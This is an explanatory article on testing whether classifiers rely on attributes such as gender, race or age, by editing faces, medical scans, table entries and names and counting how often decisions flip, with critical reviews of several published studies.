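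1. The model must fit the data reasonably well. This one adds up separate effects, but hair length mattered for women and hardly at all for men.
2. The model must include every relevant attribute. The researchers discovered too late that turning darker-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could help a network to recognise darker-skinned women, and so hide a real effect of skin tone.
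3. The model must leave out anything that the attribute under test influences. Beards and makeup are part of what makes a face look male or female, so including them may take away some of the effect of gender.

Another problem was that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably explains why long hair didn't make the networks mistake men for women. The workers had rated facial hair, so the regression could at least partly correct for the beards.

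### Why the two methods disagree

In the parliament portraits, darker-skinned women had short hair more often than lighter-skinned women. A classifier that treats short hair as male will therefore fail more often on darker-skinned women, even if it ignores skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is probably why the portraits suggested an effect of skin tone and the grids didn't.

Hair length probably explains only part of the gap. They write that almost no lighter-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues classified 46% of them as short-haired. The two teams must have drawn the line between short and long hair in very different places, and the share of the gap that hair explains depends on that line. The gap also remained when Muthukumar's team cropped out the hair.

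Face shape is a plausible additional cause, and Krishnan and colleagues, who measured the positions of facial landmarks, also suspect it. The grids were poorly suited to finding it because they were designed to darken the skin without changing the rest of the face. StyleGAN2 also tends to produce white-looking faces, so a darker-skinned woman in a grid may have a face shape more common among white women. If classifiers fail on face shapes common among African women, the grids could show no effect of skin tone and still miss the cause.

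None of this makes the original gap in error rates smaller. IBM's product misclassified about one in three of the darker-skinned women in the portraits as men. The mistake is the same for a woman whether it comes from her skin, her hair or her cheekbones, and these features appear together when she is in front of a camera. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that comparing error rates gives useful information about unequal outcomes in the population tested, but they object to inferring a cause from the comparison.

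How to fix the classifier depends on what causes its errors. The portraits suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training data. The grids suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and perhaps more older people. The paper didn't train a classifier on either mix to see which worked better.

Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't test commercial products either, because they wanted others to be able to repeat their work and companies can change a product without notice. They add that their networks make errors similar to those in the original audit. This is only modestly reassuring, because two classifiers can have identical error rates for different reasons, like the hair model and the face model that each accepted 400 women and 50 men. Muthukumar's skin-tone edits are better evidence about a commercial product, but they cover only IBM's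 product and only skin tone.

### Testing for use without editing anything

Some attributes are too hard to edit in isolation. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020) give the example of a mole's symmetry in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. Making a mole less symmetric also changes its area, border and average colour, and there are endless ways to do it. They propose a test that needs only the feature X, the network's prediction P and the true label for each picture.

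X and P may be related just because both depend on the label. Blond people in CelebA are mostly women, so even a perfect hair-colour classifier will say "blond" more often for women. The test therefore compares only pictures with the same true label, which statisticians call conditioning on the label. If X and P are still related, the test concludes that the network uses X. In symbols, it looks for evidence against

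X ⊥ P | true label

which means that X and P are independent once the label is known.

Reimers and colleagues tried this test on a network whose workings they could check. The network distinguished noisy pictures of a box from pictures of a cross, and its design forced it to rely on a single small pattern. Seven such patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so all seven were almost perfectly correlated with the network's output. The test identified the one the network used and rejected the other six.

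The test succeeded there because the noise varied independently from one pattern to another. Photographs of faces lack that independence. For a classifier with two possible labels, the test amounts to comparing error rates between groups. Among the women in the parliament portraits, IBM's product labeled 34.7% of those with darker skin and 7.1% of those with lighter skin as men, so skin tone and prediction are clearly related after conditioning on gender. By this test, the product used skin tone, yet lightening the skin corrected few errors.

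The conclusion fails because the test assumes that the true label is the only common cause of the feature and the prediction. In the portraits, skin tone is also correlated with hair length and perhaps with face shape, even among women. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that the test will flag any feature that contains a relevant one, and that it can't distinguish two features when each can be calculated from the other. A tester could also condition on hair length but, as with the regression, would then need to think of every other feature that matters.

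A negative result can also mislead. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a network that distinguishes two species of sparrow uses two features birdwatchers look for, the yellow patches near the eyes and the white throat. They found no sign that it uses the size or colour of either, but with only 120 pictures, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) ran three different tests of conditional independence because no such test is reliable for every kind of data. They also point out that the method doesn't show how a prediction would change if the feature changed. The method therefore can't supply a flip rate.

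### Comparing where a network looks

*Attention IoU* also leaves the pictures unedited, but it needs white-box access. It uses gradients to make a heat map of the parts of a face that most affect a network's answer, then measures how far the heat maps for two labels overlap. After scaling each map so that its values add up to 1, the score is:

sum of (map 1 × map 2) ÷ sum of (average of the two maps)²

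The sums run over every position in the picture. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. If one label depends 80% on the hair and 20% on the eyes, and the other has these shares reversed, the score is 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64.

In CelebA, blond hair and wavy hair are about equally correlated with the "male" label, but the heat map for blond hair overlaps more with the one for "male", scoring 0.72 compared with 0.65 for wavy hair. When networks were trained on samples of CelebA chosen to make these correlations stronger or weaker, the score for wavy hair rose and fell with the correlation, while the score for blond hair hardly changed. The paper therefore suggests that a hidden factor may be behind the link between blond hair and gender. If so, rebalancing the data by gender may not remove the bias.

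The paper shows that a network can look at the same place for two labels without using the same feature, so this result alone does not establish reliance on gender. Eyeglasses scored 0.86 with "male", although the two labels are only weakly correlated, because the network looks near the eyes for both. When the researchers trained a gender network only on people wearing glasses, it looked mainly at the mouth instead.

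The overlap between the heat maps for "blond hair" and "male" may have a similarly innocent explanation. The blond hair map differs from the one for wavy hair mainly around the eyes, and eyebrow colour is good evidence of hair colour but little evidence of waves. If the network uses eyebrow colour to identify blond hair, the map will overlap with the "male" map however the training data are balanced. A tester could check this by recolouring the eyebrows and, separately, changing their shape, then counting the flips from each edit.

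## Medical scans: whether a detectable attribute is used

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, although radiologists generally can't tell it from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) measured how well networks did this using the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These results showed that it was unsafe to assume, as many had, that race has no bearing on software that reads scans because radiologists can't see it.

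Nobody found out how the networks recognized race in X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. One-ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for the networks, and some information about race survived even in images of 4 by 4 pixels. Networks may not recognize race this well in every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less accurately, and their accuracy on race fell further at other institutions. The paper suggests that they were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups.

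Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks only to predict race. The networks' success shows that scans contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it. The researchers write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance". They worry that a diagnostic network could misuse race without any doctor being able to see it.

### Encoding and use

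A network encodes an attribute if someone can work out the attribute from the network's internal numbers. To check, a tester freezes a diagnostic network and trains a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate the attribute from the numbers in the network's last internal layer. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, notes that probes often succeed.

Suppose the last layer holds two numbers, F for fluid around the lungs and G for age, and the network's score is 3F + 0 × G. A probe can read the patient's age from G, but changing G doesn't change the score. If the score were 3F + G, the diagnosis would depend on age, but the probe would be equally accurate, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses age.

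Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, probed networks that detect effusion in chest X-rays for information about patients' age. The probe's age estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion networks had therefore learned a little about age without being trained to predict it.

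Using age isn't always a fault, because age affects the risk of many diseases. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a network that ignored these attributes might diagnose less accurately. Brown and colleagues therefore reserve the term "shortcut learning" for an effect of the attribute that makes a network less fair without considerably improving its accuracy. Shortcut learning is narrower than reliance, which includes medically sensible uses of age. The user has to decide how much improvement counts as considerable.

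### Shortcut testing

They vary how strongly a network encodes age and check whether its fairness changes too. They train each network to predict effusion and age together, and multiply the adjustments from the age task by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, a negative number makes them encode it less strongly, and zero gives an ordinary effusion network. They use 25 numbers and train five networks with each, for a total of 125.

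For each network they measure the probe's error and how much the network's own error rates change with age. They fit one logistic curve to the share of sick patients it detects at each age, and another to the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. If β₁ and β₂ are the changes in log odds per year of age, then

separation = (|β₁| + |β₂|) ÷ 2

A separation of zero means neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. If networks that encode age more strongly tend to have higher separation, Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is present.

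They tested this on the original X-rays, on a selection that exaggerated the link between age and effusion, and on one that removed it. They also tested a classifier of skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates. (The paper prints the opposite signs, because it uses the probe's error as its measure of encoding.)

| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Rank correlation | p-value |
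|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link exaggerated | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, link removed | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test detected the exaggerated link and found nothing once the ages matched. The experiment also gives good evidence that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0384 with the exaggerated link and 0.0016 without it. The paper describes these as disparities of 47% and 1.6% per decade of age. These are changes in odds, so a 47% disparity means that a network that detected 80% of cases at age 50 would detect about 85% at age 60.

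The acne result is harder to interpret. The classifiers were much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues think shortcut learning is probably not the main cause. Acne might look different in older people. But the correlation is hardly lower than the 0.22 that counted as evidence of shortcut learning for effusion. With 125 networks or fewer in each test, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the question seems open.

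They also looked at race and enlarged hearts in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have more unequal error rates (correlation 0.47). Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

Shortcut testing tests a training method and can't be applied to a finished product, because the tester needs the training data and has to train a whole family of networks. It can also miss reliance on an attribute, because it measures differences in error rates between groups. For example, if fluid is harder to see in older patients, a network might compensate by flagging them more readily. That network uses age, but its error rates may be more equal as a result.

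### A statistical test on edited scans

Ma and colleagues test a finished classifier by editing its scans. They want to know whether it has counterfactual invariance, which they define as

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z]

for every pair of values a and a′. Here ŷ is the prediction, A is self-reported race and Z is everything else that shapes the scan, such as anatomy and disease. The term "do" means that someone sets the attribute instead of observing it.

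They produce an altered scan in four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the original into a latent code.
2. A second network shifts the code a fixed distance in whatever direction removes the most information about race.
3. A diffusion model adds noise to the shifted code and then removes it, guided by a label for the desired race.
4. A decoder turns the result into a scan.

The full test, Algorithm 1 in the paper, begins by training this generator. For each test scan, it then generates a version for every racial group, runs the classifier on all the versions and calculates two quantities that should have the same average if the classifier is invariant to race. A paired t-test compares the averages by dividing the mean difference by its standard error. The test rejects the null hypothesis that the classifier is invariant when the p-value is below 0.05.

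The printed formula for the two quantities seems to contain a mistake. The first is the classifier's label for one version multiplied by its score for that version. The second is the sum of these products over all the races. A classifier that was certain every scan showed disease would be perfectly invariant, but with three races the first quantity would be 1 and the second 3. The proof relies on conditional variance, so the second quantity was probably meant to be the prediction for one version multiplied by the average score over all versions. If the score s also serves as the prediction, the difference becomes

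average of s² − (average of s)² = variance of s across the races

For scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the variance is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06, and for three equal scores it is zero. A variance can't be negative, so opposite effects on different patients would not cancel out. The code probably computes something like this variance, since the printed formula would reject almost any classifier.

Ma and colleagues first tried the test on 1,000 classifiers of artificial data, where they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. They then trained 100 classifiers on CheXpert and 100 on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection of chest X-rays, to recognise five conditions in Asian, Black and White patients. They counted a classifier as biased if setting the patient's race changed its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases.

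| Data | Biased classifiers rejected | Other classifiers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The last column, which the paper calls false alarms, includes some correct rejections. For example, a classifier whose prediction stays the same in 85% of cases is counted there, but rejecting it is correct because it isn't invariant. Comparing groups' rates of positive predictions, or their rates of detected disease, was a less reliable way to find the biased classifiers.

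The results on real scans are weaker evidence than those on artificial data. Nobody knew how much the real classifiers relied on race, so Ma and colleagues estimated it using the generator's latent codes. The test also depends on those codes, so a flaw in the generator could distort the estimate and the test in the same way. For effusion, every classifier in both collections counted as biased. Perhaps they all relied on race, but the edits may also have changed the signs of fluid.

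The paper's checks don't settle whether editing race also changes signs of disease. A race classifier classified 89% to 94% of edited scans as the intended race, and a network trained to distinguish edited scans from real ones did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58. But the second check used only healthy patients, so it can't show whether signs of disease survive an edit. If a disease is more common in one group, entanglement could cause an edit to race to alter those signs too. Ma and colleagues advise having radiologists inspect the edited scans, but their own checks relied on classifiers.

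A rejection also doesn't show how much race matters. With enough scans, the test would reject a classifier whose scores shifted by a tiny amount that never changed a diagnosis.

### Counting changed diagnoses

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, report flip rates for effusion classifiers. They generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and averaged the flip rate over all of them. They trained the classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on 28,189 examinations from MIMIC-CXR:

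| Classifier | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3% |
| 1 added to the raw score for women | 18.8% |
| 2 added to the raw score for women | 24.3% |
| Trained on data linking effusion to being female | 15.8% |
| Trained on data linking effusion to old age | 17.4% |

The second and third rows show a bias that a common check, comparing the AUC for women with the AUC for men, would miss. Adding the same number to every woman's score doesn't change how the women rank among themselves, so both AUCs stay the same, but the flip rate rises.

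The flip rate hardly rose for the classifier trained to have a sex bias, even though Ibrahim and colleagues had removed about 95% of the men with effusion and of the women without it from the training data. The way they count flips may be part of the reason. Eight of the 16 versions keep the patient's original sex, so a classifier that used only sex would flip only half the time. Nearly all the versions also change the patient's age, and flips due to age could hide a moderate effect of sex. Reporting a separate rate for versions that change only sex would help.

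Even a flip due to age is ambiguous. If the classifier's decision on a 30-year-old's X-ray flips to "effusion" when the patient is made to look 90, the classifier may be making reasonable use of older patients' higher risk of effusion. The generator may also have added fluid to the image. Effusion is one of the generator's inputs and should stay fixed when age changes, but Ibrahim and colleagues report no separate check that it did, and they say their measures depend on the generator's realism.

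*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* gives a clearer result for the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken), which has no direct medical meaning. As the planted link between view and effusion grew stronger, the share of diagnoses that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. Random alterations that kept the view the same caused no such rise. The 11% is not the rate for an unbiased classifier, because even the least biased training set had effusion in 18% of one view and 10% of the other. The rates are also imprecise, since in a second experiment at the strongest bias the average was 59%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs.

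Classifiers rather than clinicians checked whether the edits had preserved the disease. Their predictions matched the original effusion status in 72.6% of scans edited to change the view and 80.7% of those edited to change the patient's sex. Some of the mismatches may be classification errors, since the checking classifiers' AUCs on real scans were only 0.81 to 0.86. Damage to the signs of disease could account for much of the 11%, but it is unlikely to explain the rise to 47%, because the same generator edited the scans for all ten tested classifiers.

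The measured success rate of an edit depends heavily on the checker. In the paper, six public classifiers also checked one set of scans in which the generator was supposed to add or remove effusion, and their measured success rates ranged from 32% to 47%. Edits to medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, often fail too. A checker found the intended change in only 73% of those scans.

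## Changing entries in tables of personal records

Banks, employers and courts often keep personal records in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age, income or sex. Programs that edit faces or scans can make unintended changes to other features, but a tester who changes "male" to "female" in a table can be certain that every other entry stays the same. Those other entries may still reflect the person's sex, however, and a model may be using them.

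### Changing one column

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) built Themis, a tool that runs this test automatically. It generates an input, such as a loan application, runs the software, changes only the race, and runs the software again. Repeating this for many inputs gives the flip rate. The test doesn't require a generative model, an attribute checker or knowledge of the correct answers. They tried Themis on 20 systems, including 12 from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of those 12 still discriminated, in the worst case for 98% of the possible inputs in one subset.

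This test can find reliance on race that doesn't show up in a comparison of groups. In one example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% with the most savings in the other. The approval rates are equal, but if both groups have similar savings, changing only each applicant's race flips 42% of decisions (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

Changing one column can also create records that make no sense. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, has a column for family relationship with entries such as "husband". If a tester changes only the sex in a husband's record, the result describes a female husband. The model's training data probably contained no such records, so a flip might only show how the model handles odd records.

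### A flip rate of zero

Developers often leave race out of a model's inputs. Changing the race entry then does not change the model's input, so the flip rate must be zero. This is why the insurer who charged by the colour of the car passed the test when the form was edited.

Suppose a bank's model sees only postcodes. It approves every applicant from the north of a city and rejects every applicant from the south:

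| | Live in the north | Live in the south | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people in racial group A | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 people in racial group B | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Changing the race entry flips none of the 200 decisions, while changing the postcode flips all of them. Group A still gets four times as many loans as group B. The count of zero correctly shows that the model doesn't respond to the race entry, but it would be zero no matter how closely postcode followed race.

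*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) says that leaving out the protected column is ineffective because names or combinations of other details can reveal the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes looking for such proxies by checking whether particular values of a column reveal someone's group. In the loan example, an applicant with a northern postcode has an 80% chance of belonging to group A.

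### Changing the columns that depend on race

One remedy is to change race and also update every column that a causal model says depends on it. The flip rate then depends on the causal model as well as the bank's. Each of these assumptions fits the loan table perfectly:

| Assumption about race and postcode | Flip rate after changing race |
|---|---|
| Race does not affect where people live, and something else explains the link | 0% |
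| The richest 80% of group A and the richest 20% of group B live in the north, and people would keep their rank in wealth | 60% |
| Race affects the chance of living in the north, but where people live now says nothing about where they would live as members of the other group | 68% |

Under the second assumption, the decision flips for everyone except the richest 20% and the poorest 20% of each group. Under the third, 80% of the northerners in group A would move south and 20% of its southerners would move north, so the decision flips for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the group. The same calculation applies to group B. Testing the bank's model cannot show which assumption is right.

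*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a short hiring program that never reads ethnicity. It hires applicants whose college rank is less than their years of experience plus five, or whose college is in the top five. Lower numbers mean better colleges. In the paper's causal model, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the rank. The program hires an applicant from outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 17th, because 17 is less than 18. Changing the applicant's ethnicity to that group raises the rank to 22, and the program rejects them.

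This test flipped 2,250 of 30,000 decisions, whereas changing only the ethnicity entry would have flipped none. If ethnicity added 2.5 to the rank instead of 5, there would be a little over half as many flips, even though the hiring program would be the same. Akash and colleagues know that 5 is right because the code that generated their applicants uses it, but nobody has such code for real applicants.

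Programs can infer a causal model from data, but Dahal and Kacker (2026) warn in *TabChange* that these programs make mistakes and that an expert often has to check the result. Their method uses correlations instead. It measures how well the attribute predicts other columns. If the correlations are weak, it changes only the attribute. If they are strong, one network compresses the record into a code, and a second is trained to predict the attribute from that code. Training continues until the second network predicts poorly, and a decoder then rebuilds the record with the new value.

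For sex in the Adult data, where the relationship column is closely linked to sex, 99.8% of the rebuilt records obeyed patterns found in the real ones. The method therefore mostly avoids producing records that list a woman as a husband. But a plausible record may not be the one the same person would have had as the other sex. Dahal and Kacker also report links only between pairs of columns, and several weak links can together reveal someone's race. In those cases, the method may change only the race column when it should change others too.

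### FlipTest: comparing people with counterparts

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, avoid the need for a causal model by comparing each person with a similar member of the other group. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of how different two people's records are.
2. Pair every member of one group with a member of the other so that the total difference is as small as possible. (Mathematicians call this optimal transport.)
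3. Run the model on both members of each pair.
4. Collect the people whose decision differs from their counterpart's, and separate those who did better from those who did worse.
5. Calculate which columns differ most, and most consistently, between these people and their counterparts.

In the loan example, the best pairing matches 20 northerners in group A with the 20 northerners in group B, and 20 southerners in group A with 20 southerners in group B. The remaining 60 northerners in group A have to be paired with southerners in group B. The test therefore finds 60 people who got a loan when their counterpart didn't, although the model was never given anyone's race.

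Exact pairing is slow for large tables, and small changes in the data can change the pairs completely. Black and colleagues therefore trained a GAN to turn each record into an approximate counterpart. To see how many differences the approximation alone causes, they gave a model only columns with the same distribution in both groups, and about 3% of decisions still differed.

They then tested a hiring model on artificial data in which women tended to have longer hair and less work experience than men. The model saw only those two columns, and its training had pushed it towards equal hiring rates. It hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women, which looks fairly even. Yet 715 women were rejected when their male counterparts were hired, and 1,215 were hired when their counterparts were rejected. (An appendix swaps these two numbers, but women's higher hiring rate fits the version in the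 main text.)

The model adds 1.4 points for each standard deviation of hair length and 1.2 for each standard deviation of experience, so the average differences explain both groups:

| | Hair compared with counterparts | Experience compared with counterparts | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 women who did worse | 0.5 longer | 1.3 less | 0.70 − 1.56 = −0.86 |
| 1,215 women who did better | 1.6 longer | 0.6 less | 2.24 − 0.72 = +1.52 |

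The model made up for women's shorter experience by rewarding long hair, which helped long-haired women but did not help short-haired women with good experience. Comparing hiring rates would not have revealed this. The counts are only approximate. With exact pairing, the number of women who did better would exceed the number who did worse by the difference in hires, about 300, but the GAN's counterparts gave a difference of 500.

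FlipTest doesn't show that race or sex caused a decision, and its pairs can change with the measure of similarity. The test can also flag differences that many people would accept. If the bank's model used income instead of postcode, and 80 people in group A and 20 in group B had high incomes, the test would again flag 60 people. Black and colleagues therefore treat its results as a reason to investigate further.

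The FlipTest paper also compared its method with the causal model of law students from Kusner and colleagues. Replacing Black applicants with white counterparts changed 811 predictions when the causal model generated the counterparts and 835 when FlipTest did. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier had placed no Black applicants in the top half of the class, so each total is just the number of white counterparts the classifier placed there.

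### An audit of individual decisions

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, returns to changing only the protected entries, but reports the result for each person. The audit sets these entries to the values of the privileged group and compares the model's score before and after. Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so the audited models are logistic regressions trained for the study. One uses the Adult data and treats an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage of hiring. The other uses COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, and treats a low-risk label as the good outcome.

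| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Entries changed | Sex, race, over forty | Race |
| Decisions that flipped | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Decisions that flipped in the person's favour, so the real entries had harmed them | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Score for detecting flips (AUC) | 0.963 | 1.000 |

On Adult, most flips went the other way. About 7.1% of all decisions changed from "advance" to "reject" when the person received the supposedly privileged entries. That is more than half of the 12.8% of people the model had advanced. Age is the likely reason. For a white man, age is the only entry the audit can change, yet men's scores fell by 7.5 points on average. Barach treats people under forty as privileged, but older workers tend to earn more, so a model trained to predict income may well favour them. However, one worked example lists the age entry as lowering a rejected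 woman's score, so the cause remains uncertain. If age is the reason, many of these flips come from choosing the wrong group as privileged.

On COMPAS, the two percentages probably describe the same 42 people, since 2.65% rounds to 2.7%. Because there is only one entry and its weight is fixed, every flip has to go in the same direction.

The perfect detection score on COMPAS is much less impressive than it sounds. The audit tries to detect flips from the size of the change in score, |s(x) − s(x′)|, which requires knowing both scores. A flip occurs when s(x) and s(x′) are on opposite sides of the threshold, so anyone who has both scores can check for one directly.

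Barach says the perfect score is expected because COMPAS has only one protected attribute, but this is only part of the reason. In a logistic regression, changing race adds the same amount to everyone's raw number, and scores move most when they are close to 0.5. If the threshold is also 0.5, the decisions that flip are exactly the ones whose scores move most. Suppose the change adds 0.2 to the raw number:

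| Score before and after | Size of change | Flips at threshold 0.5 | Flips at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.050 | Yes | No |
| 0.786 to 0.818 | 0.032 | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.8, the decision that flips is no longer the one with the larger change, and the detection score would fall below 1 even with a single attribute.

The same problem affects the audit's advice on which cases people should review. Reviewing the 5% of Adult decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group. But the audit already identifies which rejections would become approvals. Reviewing only those cases, 0.90% of all decisions, would find every harmed person, as the audit defines harm.

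Reversing every Adult decision that flipped raised women's chance of advancing from 8% of men's to 45%, still below the 80% that US guidelines use as a warning sign. Barach explains that education and working hours, which the audit leaves unchanged, are correlated with the protected attributes. The published figures imply that the correction cut men's rate of advancing from about 18% to 8% and raised women's from 1.4% to only about 3.6%.

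### Finding out where flips occur

A flip rate doesn't show which people are affected. To find out, Akash and colleagues use a tool called Remi, which copies each record, changes the protected attribute, and updates the columns known to depend on it, for example from "husband" to "wife". Remi runs the program on both records and labels the pair "fair" if the decisions agree and "unfair" if they don't. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, to predict these labels. The tree can learn from the original record alone, from both records as separate rows, or from both side by side in one row.

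This works very well when the program has a simple rule. Akash and colleagues ran a small program for predicting reoffending on 6,908 COMPAS records, and changing the recorded sex flipped 206 decisions. The tree showed that all 206 people were aged 20 or under and had at most three prior offences.

The hiring program was harder to describe. Its decisions flip when an applicant's college rank, without the extra 5, is between their years of experience and that number plus five. These applicants form a slanted strip on a graph of rank against experience. A decision tree that splits on one column at a time can cover the strip only with many small boxes, so Remi needed about 97 rules to cover 98% of the flips. The rule that covered the most flips applied to applicants with roughly 12 to 15 years of experience and colleges ranked 15th to 17th. Sending everyone who matched a rule to a human reviewer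 left only 2 of the 2,250 flips, but also held back 2,670 applicants whose decisions would not have flipped.

For 12 neural networks trained on the Adult data, the rules covered 41% to 84% of the flips that an automatic search found. Each network needed more than 400 rules, and the average rule had 14 to 19 conditions. Such a set of rules is too complex for most people to use as an explanation. The rules are also hard to check, because nobody knows how these networks make their decisions.

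The rules also depend on the causal model. If the model did not assume that ethnicity changes college rank, the hiring program would produce no unfair pairs for Remi to explain.

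## Tests of commercial image services and language models

Companies that sell image services or language models rarely let outsiders see their training data or model internals, but a tester can still change an attribute in the input and count how often the output changes.

### Image services

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai that label photographs with terms such as "nurse" or "scientist". They searched the web for pictures of people in 129 occupations and edited the faces.

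Joo and Kärkkäinen's encoder, like Dahal and Kacker's, learns to produce a code from which a second network can't predict the attribute, in this case gender. A decoder rebuilds the face from the code and a separate number that sets how masculine the face looks. The training photographs cover values from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Joo and Kärkkäinen made seven versions of each face, from −2 to 2, so the outermost ones exaggerate the difference. For race they made five versions, to save money. They also held attributes such as smiling and age fixed, and pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph, which left the hair, clothes and background unchanged.

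For each label, they calculated

relative frequency at step k = (share of photographs with the label at step k) ÷ (share with the label at the middle step)

and fitted a straight line to these frequencies against a. The slope of the line is their measure of sensitivity. A negative slope means that the service used the label more often for feminine faces. The table shows up to two of the steepest slopes in each direction:

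| Service | More often for feminine faces | More often for masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fashion model (−0.262), model (−0.261) | Blue-collar worker (0.056), spokesperson (0.040) |
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| IBM | Anchorperson (−0.213), television reporter (−0.155) | Scientist (0.254), sociologist (0.213) |
| Clarifai | Secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268) | Film director (0.342), machinist (0.192) |

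Clarifai's slope for "film director" means that going from a = −1 to a = 1 raised the label's frequency by about 68% of its level for a neutral face. If the service attached the label to 1% of neutral faces, that would be an increase of about 0.7 percentage points. The paper doesn't report these starting levels, so readers can't convert its slopes into flip rates. Opposite flips also cancel in the slope, because it depends only on totals.

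The services generally responded less to race. No Amazon label met the paper's threshold, and the only Google label that did was "beauty", which became more common as faces became whiter. However, the steepest slope in the study was for race, at −0.69 for IBM's "woman orator", which became more common as faces became darker. So did "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323). Perhaps IBM's training data included many pictures of the Obamas. The response for "woman orator" can't be linear, because a line with that slope passing through 1 at the middle step would fall below zero at the white end.

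Pasting back only the skin prevents the accidental hair changes that affected Denton's makeup edits. But it can leave a man's face under a woman's hairstyle, so the slopes measure only the effect of cues in the face. Those cues may include makeup, because the gender editor was trained on CelebA, and makeup could well affect a label like "fashion model".

Joo and Kärkkäinen suspect that the services learned these links from pictures on the web. In their image searches, 86% of the nurses were women and 92% of the chief executives were men. The explanation is plausible, but they had no access to the training data to check it. The slopes describe the services as they were around 2020.

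### Swapping names and identity terms

Text is much easier to edit than a face, because a tester can replace one word and leave the rest unchanged. The method comes from experiments on human employers, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's test of white-sounding and Black-sounding names on résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in that test at about 3.2 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names, on a callback rate of 6.5%. It also cites a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, which found a gap of 1.6 points.

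Testers of text classifiers can swap an identity term instead. For example, they might change "gay" to "straight" in an online comment and check whether an abusive-language filter still accepts it. Sometimes the swap changes the comment's meaning. People use "gay" as an insult far more often than "straight", so a filter may be right to treat the two versions differently.

A name swap is like changing one column in a table of records, except that a name carries several signals at once. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that names associated with a race also suggest a social class, and that some are more familiar than others. First names can also hint at a person's age, because they go in and out of fashion. Any of these differences could cause a decision to flip after a name swap.

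*FairFund-Bench* (2026) addresses part of the problem by using names that people had rated as similarly competent and hard-working. It selects 40 of 533 full names, five for each combination of race and gender. Average competence ratings by race range only from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. A difference in a model's answers is therefore less likely to come from perceived competence, though the names may still differ in class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies, since they would regard some of these associations as part of what race means.

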